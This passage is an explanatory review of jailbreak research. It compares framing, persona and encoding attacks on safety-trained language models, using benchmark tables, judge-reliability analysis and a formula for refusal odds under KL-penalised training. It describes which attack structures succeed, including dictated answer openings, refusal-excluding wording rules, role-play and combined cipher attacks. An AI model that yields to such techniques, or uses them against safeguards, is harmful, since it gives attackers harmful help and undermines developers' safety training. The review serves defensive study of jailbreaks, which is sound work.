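# Why framing and persona attacks get past safety-trained language models more often than encoded requests

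## Refusals, the three kinds of attack, and how success is counted

A large language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a rewritten prompt that gets a model to answer a request it refuses when asked plainly. Some jailbreaks put the request inside a story, a professional task or a role for the model to play. Others disguise the letters of the request. The first kind tends to work more often, though there are exceptions, and on some models the second kind works better. The measured difference depends a good deal on what a researcher counts as a success.

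### How a model learns to refuse

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) lists language modelling, instruction following and safety as three things that developers train a chat model for. Language modelling, or pretraining, comes first. An algorithm runs the model over a very large body of text and keeps adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, so that the token that actually comes next becomes a little more probable. This teaches the model languages, programming, facts and often the workings of common ciphers, because all of these help with prediction. But a pretrained model has no settled habit of answering, so it may continue a question with four more questions, as an exam paper would.

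Models learn this habit through instruction tuning. Developers first train the model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Then they often train it on people's preferences between answers, which makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual sequence.

Safety training uses the same methods on different data. The example answers now include refusals of harmful requests, and human raters, or an AI model standing in for them, rate a refusal above a harmful answer. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text, with no separate step that inspects the request first. (Companies often add filters that do this, but outside the model.) After safety training, a harmful request makes the opening words of a refusal far more probable than the opening words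 of an answer, and later tokens tend to continue in the same direction. A prompt that shifts those probabilities can therefore get an answer instead of a refusal. Wei and colleagues proposed that a prompt can do this either by putting other training objectives in conflict with safety or by taking a form that the model can read but that safety training never covered.

SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* describes "safe-completion", which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025 instead of refusal-based training. The method aims to make answers more helpful while keeping them safe, so a model trained this way may answer without refusing and still do what its developer wanted. Jailbreak results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which had new robustness training, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

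### What each attack changes

Suppose a bakery instructs its chat model never to reveal a cake recipe, and the model refuses when a customer asks for it. This is an imperfect stand-in for refusals of harmful requests, which come from training rather than from an instruction, but it is close to a task that researchers have set. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack a small Italian and English model, and one of the nine tasks was to make it disclose a word it had been instructed to hide.

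A **framing attack** leaves the request readable but changes its context. The customer asks for the recipe as part of a short story about a pastry chef, or for a food-safety study. The new context changes the apparent reason for asking and the kind of text an answer would be.

A **persona attack** asks the model to answer as a character who would normally comply. For example, the customer tells the model to play a retired baker who shares every recipe with anyone who asks. The request is again in plain words, and the customer need not give a reason for it. Persona attacks are hard to separate from framing because stories have characters, and Giarrusso and colleagues group role play, fiction and harmless-looking contexts into one family.

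An **encoding attack** changes how the request is written but not its context or speaker. The customer sends the same question in a cipher, with digits in place of some letters, or in a different script. The attack can fail because the model decodes the question and refuses it, or because the model doesn't decode it and replies with something irrelevant. A customer who writes a story about a pastry chef risks only a refusal.

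Some prompts, such as translated requests, don't fit neatly into these three kinds. Translation keeps the meaning and changes the writing, so it looks like an encoding, and MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it under obfuscation. But a question in Zulu isn't disguised, because people use Zulu for ordinary writing, and a model may have learned to refuse requests in it. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving out cross-lingual attacks. Its taxonomy was written for MLCommons, an organisation that runs shared AI benchmarks.

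Structured formats are even harder to classify. The customer might ask for the recipe as entries in a data file, or put the question inside one. Every word stays legible, as in a framing attack, but the prompt as a whole doesn't look like normal conversation. Maple and colleagues group such wrappers with encodings, while MITRE gives constrained output formats their own entry. The same MLCommons taxonomy puts simple letter substitutions in a family called perturbation instead of with encodings. So a published average for "encoding" may include prompts with no disguised letters and leave out some that have them.

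Some prompts combine kinds of attack, such as one that asks the model to play a retired baker who replies only in cipher. In the MLCommons work, Maple and colleagues assign every prompt to exactly one category by its dominant mechanism, and set aside prompts where no mechanism dominates. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled their 1,364 conversations with combinations of techniques, and they note that attackers often combine role play with other devices. The MLCommons rule makes comparisons cleaner but leaves out some of what attackers actually do, while a dataset full of mixtures makes it hard to attribute success to any single technique.

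### Counting successes

The usual measure is the **attack success rate**, the share of attacked prompts whose responses a judge counts as violating. Studies that use this definition can still count different units. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) counts requests, treating a request as a success if any permitted attempt gets through. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) counts individual responses.

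Counting a request as a success if any attempt at it works favors attacks that make more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works one time in a hundred therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing how attacks are run can reverse their ranking. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a nested science-fiction frame by 32 percentage points when the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses and the frame only one. When each could draw at most five and the rewriting attack used a simpler search, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points.

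A success rate also needs a baseline, because models answer some harmful requests without an attack. In the v1.0 benchmark, eight open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) gave violating responses to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the requests that used an attack. Maple and colleagues call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap.

Hand-labelling every response is slow and expensive, so most studies use an automated judge. The simplest judge searches for stock refusal phrases and records a success when it finds none. Others are classifiers (models trained on labelled responses) or general language models that follow written scoring instructions. The standard a judge should apply is less settled. Maple and colleagues, who could not always reproduce published success rates, found three in use: the model does not explicitly refuse, it makes a substantive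 attempt at the request, or its response fulfils the harmful purpose. Wei and colleagues had used a standard close to the second. They separated refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases, and did not score the on-topic responses for quality.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) made the difference between not refusing and giving usable harmful help a research subject of its own. Yong and colleagues had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the model agreed to help, but its full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They argued that a model must be both willing and able to give useful harmful help, and that older judges measured mainly willingness.

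StrongREJECT, a benchmark by Souly and colleagues, has 313 forbidden requests and a scoring rubric. A refusal scores zero. Any other response is rated from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and for how convincing it is, and its score is the average of the two ratings after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Souly and colleagues checked the rubric against 1,361 human-labelled responses. On the 0-to-1 scale, phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on average, while the rubric overstated it by 0.01. Phrase matching's ranking of jailbreak methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39).

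That last result matters most for comparing kinds of attack. If a judge inflated every attack equally, the ranking would survive. Nguyen and colleagues give the clearest recent evidence that it does not. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests each, and scored the results three ways. Three of the attacks show the pattern:

| Attack | No refusal phrase found | Trained classifier | Language model using StrongREJECT criteria |
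|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction frame | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight by the first two methods and last by the third. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for the whole set, so it isn't possible to tell from the table alone which judge is right. But they did read the 50 selected Vicuna responses for translation, and 31 only translated the request back into English. The small models they tested may also handle Zulu or Guarani poorly, and a stronger model could be better at both answering and refusing.

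Developers and benchmark builders now use different standards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (a safety report published with the model) uses a measure called "not_unsafe", which checks whether the output breaks the company's policy. For the same measure in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI used language models as graders. This check doesn't measure how useful the output would be to an attacker. The v1.0 benchmark treats refusal only as an intermediate signal. Its judge looks for a refusal, decodes the response if necessary, then gives two scores from 0 to 2: *legitimization*, for treating the harmful act as acceptable, and *enablement*, for information that would help someone carry it out. For most categories of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response violating. A response that enthusiastically endorses the act but contains no usable information can therefore count as violating, while StrongREJECT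 would score it low. This could favour persona attacks, since a character who approves of the act may endorse it without explaining how to do it.

None of these judges is very reliable on responses to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several of them with 6,642 human labels and found average performance only slightly better than chance. Its human labellers marked whether a response complied, not whether the content would work. They saw only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, so the result is mostly about false alarms on hard cases. But in a much smaller check, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the classifier from HarmBench, another jailbreak benchmark, agreed with human labels 82% of the time in one setting and 90% in another.

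In a test on human-labelled responses, the v1.0 judge passed 16.4% of the violating ones as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as violating. These rates cannot both hold across the whole benchmark, because the judge would then report a violating rate of at least 37.9%, about twice what the benchmark found. The labelled responses were presumably harder to judge than average. A bigger problem for comparing kinds of attack is that Maple and colleagues had to drop the results for one whole category, "Content Framing & Deception", because of a limitation in the judge.

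### Activations and directions

Even a perfect judge can assess only the model's output. If the bakery's model answers a ciphered question with a remark about the weather, the judge can't tell whether the model understood the question. One remedy is to compare how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests in the same format. The difference is called the harm gap. Another remedy is to examine what happens inside the model while it processes the prompt.

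Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, often several thousand. The list passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, and each layer revises it based on the surrounding text. The numbers at a given layer are the model's **activations** there. Patterns across many of these numbers often have a clear meaning, though a single number rarely does.

A **direction** is a pattern of this kind. North-east on a map is a fixed mixture of north and east, and every town lies some distance along it. A direction in a model's activations is likewise a fixed mixture, but of thousands of numbers instead of two, and every prompt lies some distance along it. A researcher could find one in the bakery's model by recording the activations for a hundred questions that the model refuses and a hundred that it answers, averaging each set, and subtracting one average from the other.

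Researchers can then read a direction by measuring how far along it a new prompt falls, which shows only what the direction correlates with. They can also intervene by adding the direction to the activations, or removing it, while the model runs. The *refusal direction* is so named because removing it makes a model refuse less, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. A separate *harmfulness direction* tracks whether a request is harmful, regardless of how the model responds.

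Directions can mislead. If the refused questions in the bakery experiment all happened to be longer than the answered ones, the difference between the averages would partly reflect length. A model may also represent some things in ways that no single direction captures, so failing to find a direction does not show that the information is missing.

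## What direct comparisons of the attacks show

A persona attack from one paper is hard to compare with a cipher from another because the papers use different requests, models and judges. A fair comparison tests several kinds of attack on the same models and scores every response the same way. In most studies that do this, persona attacks succeed more often than encoded requests, but the margin ranges from very wide to barely detectable, and on a few models encoded requests succeed more often.

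### Eight open-weight models

The MLCommons v1.0 benchmark is the broadest recent test. Maple and colleagues ran it on three small models and five large ones, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. In a screening round, most models had handled these requests safely, but at least two had not. Each model then received the requests both in plain form and with the attacks applied, always as a single message. Before the main run, they tried several published configurations of each attack on three models and kept the configurations that worked best, so poor configuration does not explain why the encodings succeeded less often.

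| Attack category | Mean rate of violating responses | Points above the plain requests (11.08%) |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% | 24.6 |
| Wrappers and schemas | 32.8% | 21.7 |
| Encoding, direct override, perturbation | 12.0% to 14.9% | 0.9 to 3.8 |

Direct override means telling the model to ignore its rules, and perturbation means making small changes to wording or spelling. Role-play roughly tripled the rate of violating responses relative to the baseline, while the attacks in the bottom row barely changed it.

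The wrapper result matters as much as the role-play result because it shows that a persona is not the only thing that works. A wrapper such as a data file need not contain a character or a story. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks do well when they add a legitimising frame or a structured container for the output, and do worse when they only change the surface form of the request.

The benchmark has no figure for framing in the narrow sense, the category that Maple and colleagues had to drop. The table therefore compares personas and wrappers with encodings, and probably leaves out many requests presented as research or professional work. The remaining eleven attacks cover at least six categories, an average of fewer than two each, so one unusually effective or ineffective attack could change a category's rate a lot.

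The judge's false alarms could also account for part of the gap, since Maple and colleagues warn that its errors may vary with the length and format of a response. Role-play and encoding differ by at least 21 points, so false alarms could explain the whole gap only if they raised role-play's measured success rate by that much more than encoding's. That is a large error, but it is possible for a judge that flagged more than a third of the safe responses in its own test. The judge might also miss harmful answers that a model wrote in code, which would widen the gap further.

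The effect of the attacks also differed by model size. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, all in the large group, gave fewer violating responses under attack than without one, and GPT-OSS 120B gave only 3.3 percentage points more. The three small models gave about 21 points more. If the overall rise of 7.57 points is a plain average over the eight models, the five large ones must average slightly below zero (3 × 21 + 5x = 8 × 7.57 gives x ≈ −0.5). Nearly all of the net increase therefore came from the small models, which are also the most likely to be unable to read a cipher. Maple and colleagues caution that the encoding rates may be low because models failed to decode the requests, not because they refused them. They are withholding the rates for each category on each model until they can attach margins of error, so the published figures do not show whether role-play still has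 the highest rate on the large models alone.

The attacks' effect also varied with the kind of harm. The share of violating responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons, but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. The attacks raised this share most where models had refused most often without them, so a set of requests that models often answer anyway will tend to make attacks look weaker.

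### People improvising against a small model

Giarrusso and colleagues had students at Sapienza University of Rome write their own prompts, rather than use the fixed prompts of a benchmark. Each student had a two-hour session with the model, Minerva-7B, and could send several messages per conversation. Impersonation or fiction worked in 105 of 696 conversations (15.1%). Encoding or obfuscation worked in 13 of 139 (9.4%), the lowest rate of the seven families of technique. Asking with no technique worked in 7 of 110 (6.4%).

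The order matches the MLCommons result, but the evidence is much weaker. The two rates differ by 5.7 percentage points, with a pooled standard error of about 3.2 points. That gives z ≈ 1.8, slightly below the conventional threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

Even this calculation is too favorable, because it treats the conversations as independent. The same 48 people produced all of them, and one conversation can count in several families, so the seven families have 2,296 labels in total for 1,364 conversations. For example, a conversation in which a student asked a fictional character to reply with misspelled words would count toward both rates.

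The students also chose which techniques to use on which tasks. One task, getting the model to break an arbitrary rule in its instructions, had a 48% success rate and skewed the overall results. If students favoured role-play on that task, role-play would look better for that reason alone. The encoding family also includes paraphrases, less common languages and instructions hidden in files, so its 9.4% success rate isn't specific to ciphers and unusual scripts.

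### Models on which the order changes

The first systematic comparison found opposite results on two models. In 2023 Wei and colleagues tested a range of attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' safety testing, and labelled the responses by hand. On GPT-4 the best persona prompt got on-topic answers to 24 of the 32 requests (0.75), while Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, got 11 (0.34). On Claude v1.3 Base64 got 12 (0.38), and four persona prompts got almost nothing. The paper's text gives 0% for every role-play attack on Claude, but its table gives 0.09 (three requests) for one of them.

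The result from the first 32 requests held on a further 317, where the same persona prompt scored 0.86 on GPT-4 and 0.00 on Claude v1.3. There is some evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role-play.

Scores also varied widely among attacks of the same kind. Two other persona prompts scored 0.53 and 0.50 on GPT-4, and a fourth scored 0. The fourth prompt's text scored 0.53 when Wei and colleagues moved it into the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts). Three versions of the Base64 attack ranged from 0.09 to 0.34. A comparison of just one persona prompt with one version of Base64 could therefore have suggested that encodings work better on GPT-4.

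Two years later, *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 questions that providers' policies forbid and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. With no attack, the models gave violating answers to 42% of the questions, because the set includes topics, such as political campaigning, that policies restrict but models mostly discuss. Three widely shared persona prompts averaged 62%, 43% and 43% across the models, against 16% for Base64 and 30% for translation into Zulu. On average, two of the three persona prompts gained almost nothing over asking plainly, and Base64 made a violating answer much less likely.

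Four of the nine models show how much the picture depends on the target:

| Model | Three persona prompts | Base64 | Zulu | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.99, 0.91, 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00, 0.56, 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0.62, 0.08, 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

Persona prompts easily beat encoded requests on Vicuna. Results on GPT-4 were mixed. One persona prompt comfortably beat Base64, one roughly tied with it, and one failed, while translation into Zulu beat them all. On Llama 3.1, the persona prompts did worse than no attack, so the model must have refused some questions inside a persona prompt that it would have answered when asked directly. Base64 did no better. Any reversal of the order on Llama 3.1 comes from translation, which doesn't fit well in the encoding category.

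Chu and colleagues observe that most of the obfuscation attacks are specific to certain models and often do well on the more capable ones, such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. They think this is because those models can process rare languages and encoded text that the others can't. *RedDarwin* (2026) also found that results depend on the target model, with role-play the strongest category on two models and translation on a third.

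### Closed frontier models

The MLCommons panel had no closed models, and the closed models in the two older comparisons are long out of date. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested attacks on three more recent Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. In one family of attacks, another language model rewrote each request once, using persuasive devices such as appeals to authority, role-play and hypotheticals. A second family applied six fixed templates to every request. Franco counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the response as harmful.

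| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Six fixed templates, pooled | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Repeated rewriting by tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Franco reads these results as a weakness to framing rather than encoding. The table alone doesn't establish that, because the published rate pools all six fixed templates, which include a stock persona and an encyclopedia-style frame as well as Base64 and ciphers.

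The totals still limit how well any single encoding could have done. Each of the six templates accounts for 7,826 attempts, and together they produced 80 successes on Opus 4.8. Even if one encoding had produced all 80, its success rate would have been only 1.0%, a third of the rate for persuasive rewriting. On Fable 5 there were 17 successes, so no template can have exceeded 0.22%, about half the persuasive rate. By Franco's count, then, persuasive rewriting succeeded more often than any encoding tested on either model.

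By the same calculation, it also beat the stock persona. On these models, whether another model wrote the attack for the particular request seems to matter more than whether the attack uses a frame or a code. Fixed templates have circulated for years, so developers have had time to train against them.

The count may understate how often encoded attacks succeed. The five judges saw only the responses that an earlier automated scorer had flagged, so they would not have counted a harmful answer in a code the scorer could not read. The success rate of persuasion also varied widely between model versions. Persuasion succeeded 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against the older Fable 5, though Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the difference.

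Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a milder rule. In *SHAPE*, they instructed models to tutor students in linear algebra and to withhold the solution from any student who had not mastered the concepts it required. Without an attack, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro withheld it in 91%, 94% and 99% of these cases. When the student's message added a role-play, those figures fell to 74%, 24% and 4%. In preliminary experiments, the models mostly resisted attacks that used ciphers.

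This is indirect evidence about safety training, because the rule came from a system prompt and solving an algebra problem is harmless. Zhao and colleagues suspect that general safety training already deals with ciphers but does not teach models to protect a teaching rule. If they are right, part of the gap between role-play and ciphers here comes from the rule being new to the models, and the gap would be smaller for ordinary harmful requests.

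### Combined attacks

An attacker can also combine framing with encoding, and in 2023 this was the most effective approach. The strongest combination that Wei and colleagues tested included an encoding, a request for a particular kind of web page and several instructions about how to answer. With GPT-4, it succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests, compared with 75% for the best persona prompt. With Claude v1.3, it succeeded on 81%, compared with 9%. On the larger set of 317 requests, it succeeded on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude v1.3.

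Having several chances in one message does not fully explain why combined attacks did well on Claude v1.3. The simplest combination joined Base64 to two instructions about the form of the answer. Used separately, those three parts succeeded on 12, 5 and 0 of the 32 requests, so they covered at most 17 different requests between them. The combination succeeded on 21, so at least four requests got through only when the parts worked together. On GPT-4 the same combination scored 0.56, below the best persona prompt, so adding parts did not always beat choosing one good prompt. Wei and colleagues also class that persona prompt as a combination, because it adds detailed instructions to the role, so the difference between "a persona" and "a combination" is partly one of degree.

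A combination that depends on an encoding can help only if the model can read the encoding. Chu and colleagues tested a similar combination, which scored 0.74 on GPT-4 and 0.78 on DeepSeek-V3. On Vicuna it scored only 0.13, while a plain question scored 0.52.

The Sapienza conversations show a similar pattern on a small scale. Giarrusso and colleagues' most successful pair of techniques was dictating how the answer should begin and setting a harmless goal beside the harmful one. This pair succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%), compared with 185 of 1,364 (14%) overall. Twenty conversations is a very small sample, and picking the best pair after seeing the results exaggerates its success. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also got their highest success rates from combined attacks on a 14-billion-parameter model, and obfuscation succeeded less often than fictional and professional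 scenarios.

Adding an encoding does not always make an attack more successful. In *Poisoned Skills* (2026), a persona attack had a mean success rate of 44.8%. Adding one form of obfuscation left the rate almost unchanged at 43.4%, and adding the other cut it to 30.1%.

Experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) still use encodings against deployed models, however. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes 28 jailbreaks, most of them developed by experienced red-teamers against deployed safeguards. Nineteen use ciphers, and some of the 28 combine several strategies. A cipher may help a prompt get past filters outside the model, while other parts of the prompt address the model's own refusal. The collection does not show what share of all successful attacks use ciphers.

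### What the ranking supports

The evidence supports the claim that framing and persona attacks work better than encoded requests on average. Across the open-weight models in the MLCommons panel, personas and structured wrappers got more violating responses than disguised letters did. On two closed Anthropic models, persuasive rewriting worked better than every encoding tested. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the largest study used an error-prone judge. There is less evidence for framing without a persona than for personas, because the largest study has no usable result for it and Franco's persuasive rewrites combine framing with personas.

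The kind of attack is a poor predictor of whether a particular prompt will work. Persona prompts scored anywhere from 0 to 0.75 on GPT-4 in the same experiment, and the model matters at least as much as the category. The ranking also matters less to an attacker who can try every attack, because for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the attacks that Wei and colleagues tested worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude v1.3.

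The rates also don't show why one kind of attack does better, but they are evidence against some explanations. An explanation based only on stories and characters doesn't easily account for the wrappers, which did nearly as well as role-play without using either. Claude v1.3 and Llama 3.1 refused almost all role-play attacks, so it is also hard to argue that models are simply weak against role-play.

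## The view that safety competes with other training objectives

In 2023 Wei and colleagues proposed an explanation for both role-play and structured wrappers, which they called **competing objectives**. Developers train a single model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives roughly agree on most prompts, but an attacker can write one that makes them conflict. Refusing would then mean disobeying an instruction or writing improbable text, and the model may produce the harmful answer instead.

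### How a prompt makes refusal costly

When a customer asks a bakery's model in one plain sentence for a recipe it was trained to withhold, refusing conflicts little with its other training objectives. Many documents contain a question followed by a polite no, and the customer gave no other instructions. If the customer instead supplies half a story about a pastry chef and asks for the next page, in the chef's voice and without interruptions, a refusal would break off the story, which rarely happens in published fiction. It would also disobey several instructions that are harmless in themselves. The model's tendency to refuse may be as strong as before, but its tendencies to continue the text plausibly and to follow instructions now work against it.

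Wei and colleagues describe how an attack succeeds in two stages. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to obey the harmless-looking part of an attack, such as a rule about how the answer should start. Once an answer has started cooperatively, a sudden refusal becomes very unlikely, because texts in the pretraining data seldom switch from cooperating to refusing. Wei and colleagues found both stages in a widely shared persona prompt, which combined dense instructions for playing the character with a fixed label at the start of the reply.

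Wei and colleagues think the root cause is probably the training objective, not the size of the model or its data. Their example is InstructGPT, which they name as the basis for OpenAI's GPT-4. Its objective includes a penalty for moving away from the base model and a term for continuing to predict pretraining text well. Training therefore trades safety against prediction from the start, and they argued that scale would not remove the conflict. They suggested that developers might have to bring human values into pretraining itself. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks into those that exploit competing objectives and those that exploit mismatched generalization, the rival explanation from the same 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues.

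### What happens when the added instruction changes

If the explanation is right, an attack should mostly stop working once its added instructions no longer conflict with refusing. Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with two simple attacks, using their set of 32 harmful requests. One attack told the model to begin its answer with a cooperative phrase. The other set rules about wording that excluded the usual refusals.

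GPT-4 answered one request when asked plainly. It answered seven when the prompt dictated the opening of its reply, but only two when that opening was a neutral greeting. It answered eight when the prompt set rules for the wording of its reply, and none when those rules were changed to encourage refusal. Claude v1.3 answered five requests under the wording rules and none under the inverted rules, and neither dictated opening worked on it.

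These numbers are small. Both versions of an attack used the same requests, so the comparison depends on how many requests changed from refused to answered. For the dictated opening on GPT-4, at best five requests changed, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time (2 × ½⁵). For the wording rules, at best eight changed, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance 0.8% of the time. Inverted rules aren't a neutral control, because they invite a refusal, but GPT-4 answered only one plain request, so inviting refusals could not have reduced its answers by much.

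A prompt with the inverted rules is also about as long and odd as one with the original rules, so length and oddness alone can't explain the attack's success. Wei and colleagues showed that the content of an added instruction matters, but without access to either model's weights or training data, they could only infer that it acts through a conflict between training objectives.

### The odds of refusal

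The conflict has a simple mathematical form. Suppose developers reward good answers but subtract a penalty for every departure from the model they started with. For each prompt x, training then maximises

average of r(x,y) − b × KL(p‖p0)

Here r(x,y) is the reward for answer y, p is the trained model and p0 is the base model. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(p/p0) over the trained model's answers, and it is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The number b sets the size of the penalty. The base model has usually already had instruction tuning.

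Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what the penalty is for. Without it, the ideal model would produce only the highest-reward text, every time. With it, training resembles updating a belief, where the base model supplies the starting probabilities and the reward supplies the evidence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the ideal trained model as

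p(y|x) = p0(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/b) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best possible, call this distribution p* and substitute it into the objective, which becomes b log Z(x) − b × KL(p‖p*). Training can change only the second term, and that term is largest, at zero, when p equals p*.

Now suppose that every refusal earns the same reward and every harmful answer earns a lower one. Call the difference the reward margin. Dividing the total probability of refusing by the total probability of answering makes Z(x) cancel, and leaves

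odds of refusal after training = odds before training × exp(margin/b)

Prediction enters through the odds before training. Instruction following enters there too, because p0 has usually learned to follow instructions, and it enters again through the margin if the reward also favours helpful answers. Safety training has to overcome both. The following numbers are invented to show how this can fail:

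| Case | Odds before | Margin/b | Odds after | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1:20 | 6 | 20:1 | 95% |
| Framed request | 1:2000 | 6 | 1:5 | 17% |
| Framed request, larger margin | 1:2000 | 12 | 81:1 | 99% |
| Framed request, only the margin changes | 1:20 | 1.4 | 1:5 | 17% |

In the top row, safety training multiplies the odds of refusing rather than answering by exp(6), about 403, and the model nearly always refuses. In the second row, the frame lowers those odds in the base model by a factor of 100. Safety training still multiplies them by 403, but this is no longer enough to make the model refuse nearly every time. This can happen even if the model judges the request correctly.

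Base models that have been tested refuse more often than the invented one. The online post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that pretrained models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%. The odds of refusal rise from about 0.9 to 9, which corresponds to a margin/b of about 2.3. This figure is rough because it pools requests with very different odds.

Context alone can also shift the base odds substantially. A comment on *Base LLMs refuse too* describes a test of Pythia 12B, a base model trained on text that predates ChatGPT. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers, and 100% after a short description of a helpful and polite assistant. This context made refusal more likely, and some of the refusals were confused, but the formula requires only that context can shift the odds by a large factor.

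### What the formula assumes

The formula describes the best possible result of one kind of training, which developers may not use. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, drops the penalty because such models can move far from their starting point anyway. A model may still stay fairly close without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning without an explicit penalty moved the model less than supervised fine-tuning did for the same gain on the new task.

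That doesn't fully justify the formula. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, reinforcement learning tends towards the model that solves the task while staying closest to the base model. If the task were refusing, that model would refuse every harmful request in its training set, however unlikely refusal had been at first. A frame could then succeed only on prompts unlike those in training. The formula fits refusals learned by imitating examples even less well, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from the base model.

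In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) tested the base model's role more directly. They attribute jailbreaks to the penalty that ties the trained model to an earlier one, which can still produce harmful answers. For harmful prompts only, they computed the penalty against how the earlier model would respond if reminded to follow ethical standards. In the formula, this raises the odds of refusal before training without changing the reward.

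On the benchmark HarmBench, the average success rate over plain requests and ten attacks fell from 42.0% to 36.95%. The direction of the change fits the view that safety competes with other objectives, but the drop was modest and not specific to framing attacks. The success rate fell by 4.0 percentage points for plain requests, 6.1 for human-written jailbreaks and only 1.75 for persuasive rewording.

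Another assumption is that training reaches the ideal on every prompt. Real training uses a limited set of prompts, and the model has to generalize to the rest. The reward often comes from another model that imitates human preferences, and Korbak and colleagues note that such reward models have exploitable errors. An attack that uses a new kind of story may therefore succeed because safety training never covered anything like it, even if the model would have refused a familiar one.

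The most important assumption for framing is that the margin stays the same. Su and colleagues' theory assumes that the wording around a request never changes whether it is harmful, though they acknowledge that context can affect what counts as harm. A customer with a nut allergy has a stronger case for knowing what is in the cake than a rival baker. A rater might reasonably want the model to answer the customer, so the margin should be smaller. A false claim of an allergy could have the same effect.

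In the bottom row of the table, reducing margin/b from 6 to 1.4 with the base odds unchanged gives the same 17% chance of refusal as the hundredfold change in base odds. Refusal rates alone therefore cannot show whether a model still treats the request as harmful or now treats it as acceptable. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) favours the explanation that the model's judgement of harm is unchanged, and describes these attacks as steering the model through channels outside its interpretation of harmful meaning.

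### Forcing an answer format

An instruction about the form of the answer is a better test than a story because it changes fewer things at once. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, put 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, both with four answer choices and in an open form without them. When the models had to reply with a letter, they almost never refused, even on questions that they mostly refused in open form. They answered the questions they had mostly refused in open form about as accurately as the others.

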